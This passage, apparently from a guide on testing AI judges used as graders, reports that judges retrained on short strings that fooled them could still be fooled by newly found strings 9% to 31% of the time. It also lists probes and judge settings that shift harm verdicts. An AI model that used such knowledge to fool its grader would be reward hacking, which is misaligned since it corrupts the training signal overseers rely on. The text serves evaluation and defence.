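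A repaired judge, like a repaired rule, can still be fooled by new inputs. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers retrained a judge on short strings that had fooled it. Its false positives during later training fell from an average of 655 to 42, but a new search found other strings that the repaired judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

A tester can't read a judge's conditions the way they can read a regex, but many of the same probes work. A refusal that names a dangerous subject tests whether the judge can distinguish mentioning a topic from complying with a request, and an empty answer tests whether the judge requires an answer at all. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false positives and false negatives on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, and tracking a more trustworthy grader's verdicts alongside the rewards.

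The tester also has to probe the judge with the same settings it will have in use. Wan and colleagues had GPT-4o rate responses from 1 to 5 for harm. Counting ratings of 3 or more as harmful gave a harm rate of 4.6%, while counting only ratings of 5 gave 1.3%. They recommend that studies report the judge's prompt, model version and cutoff. Changing any of these can alter the verdicts, so the tester should then rerun the probes and label a fresh sample, just as they would after editing a rule.
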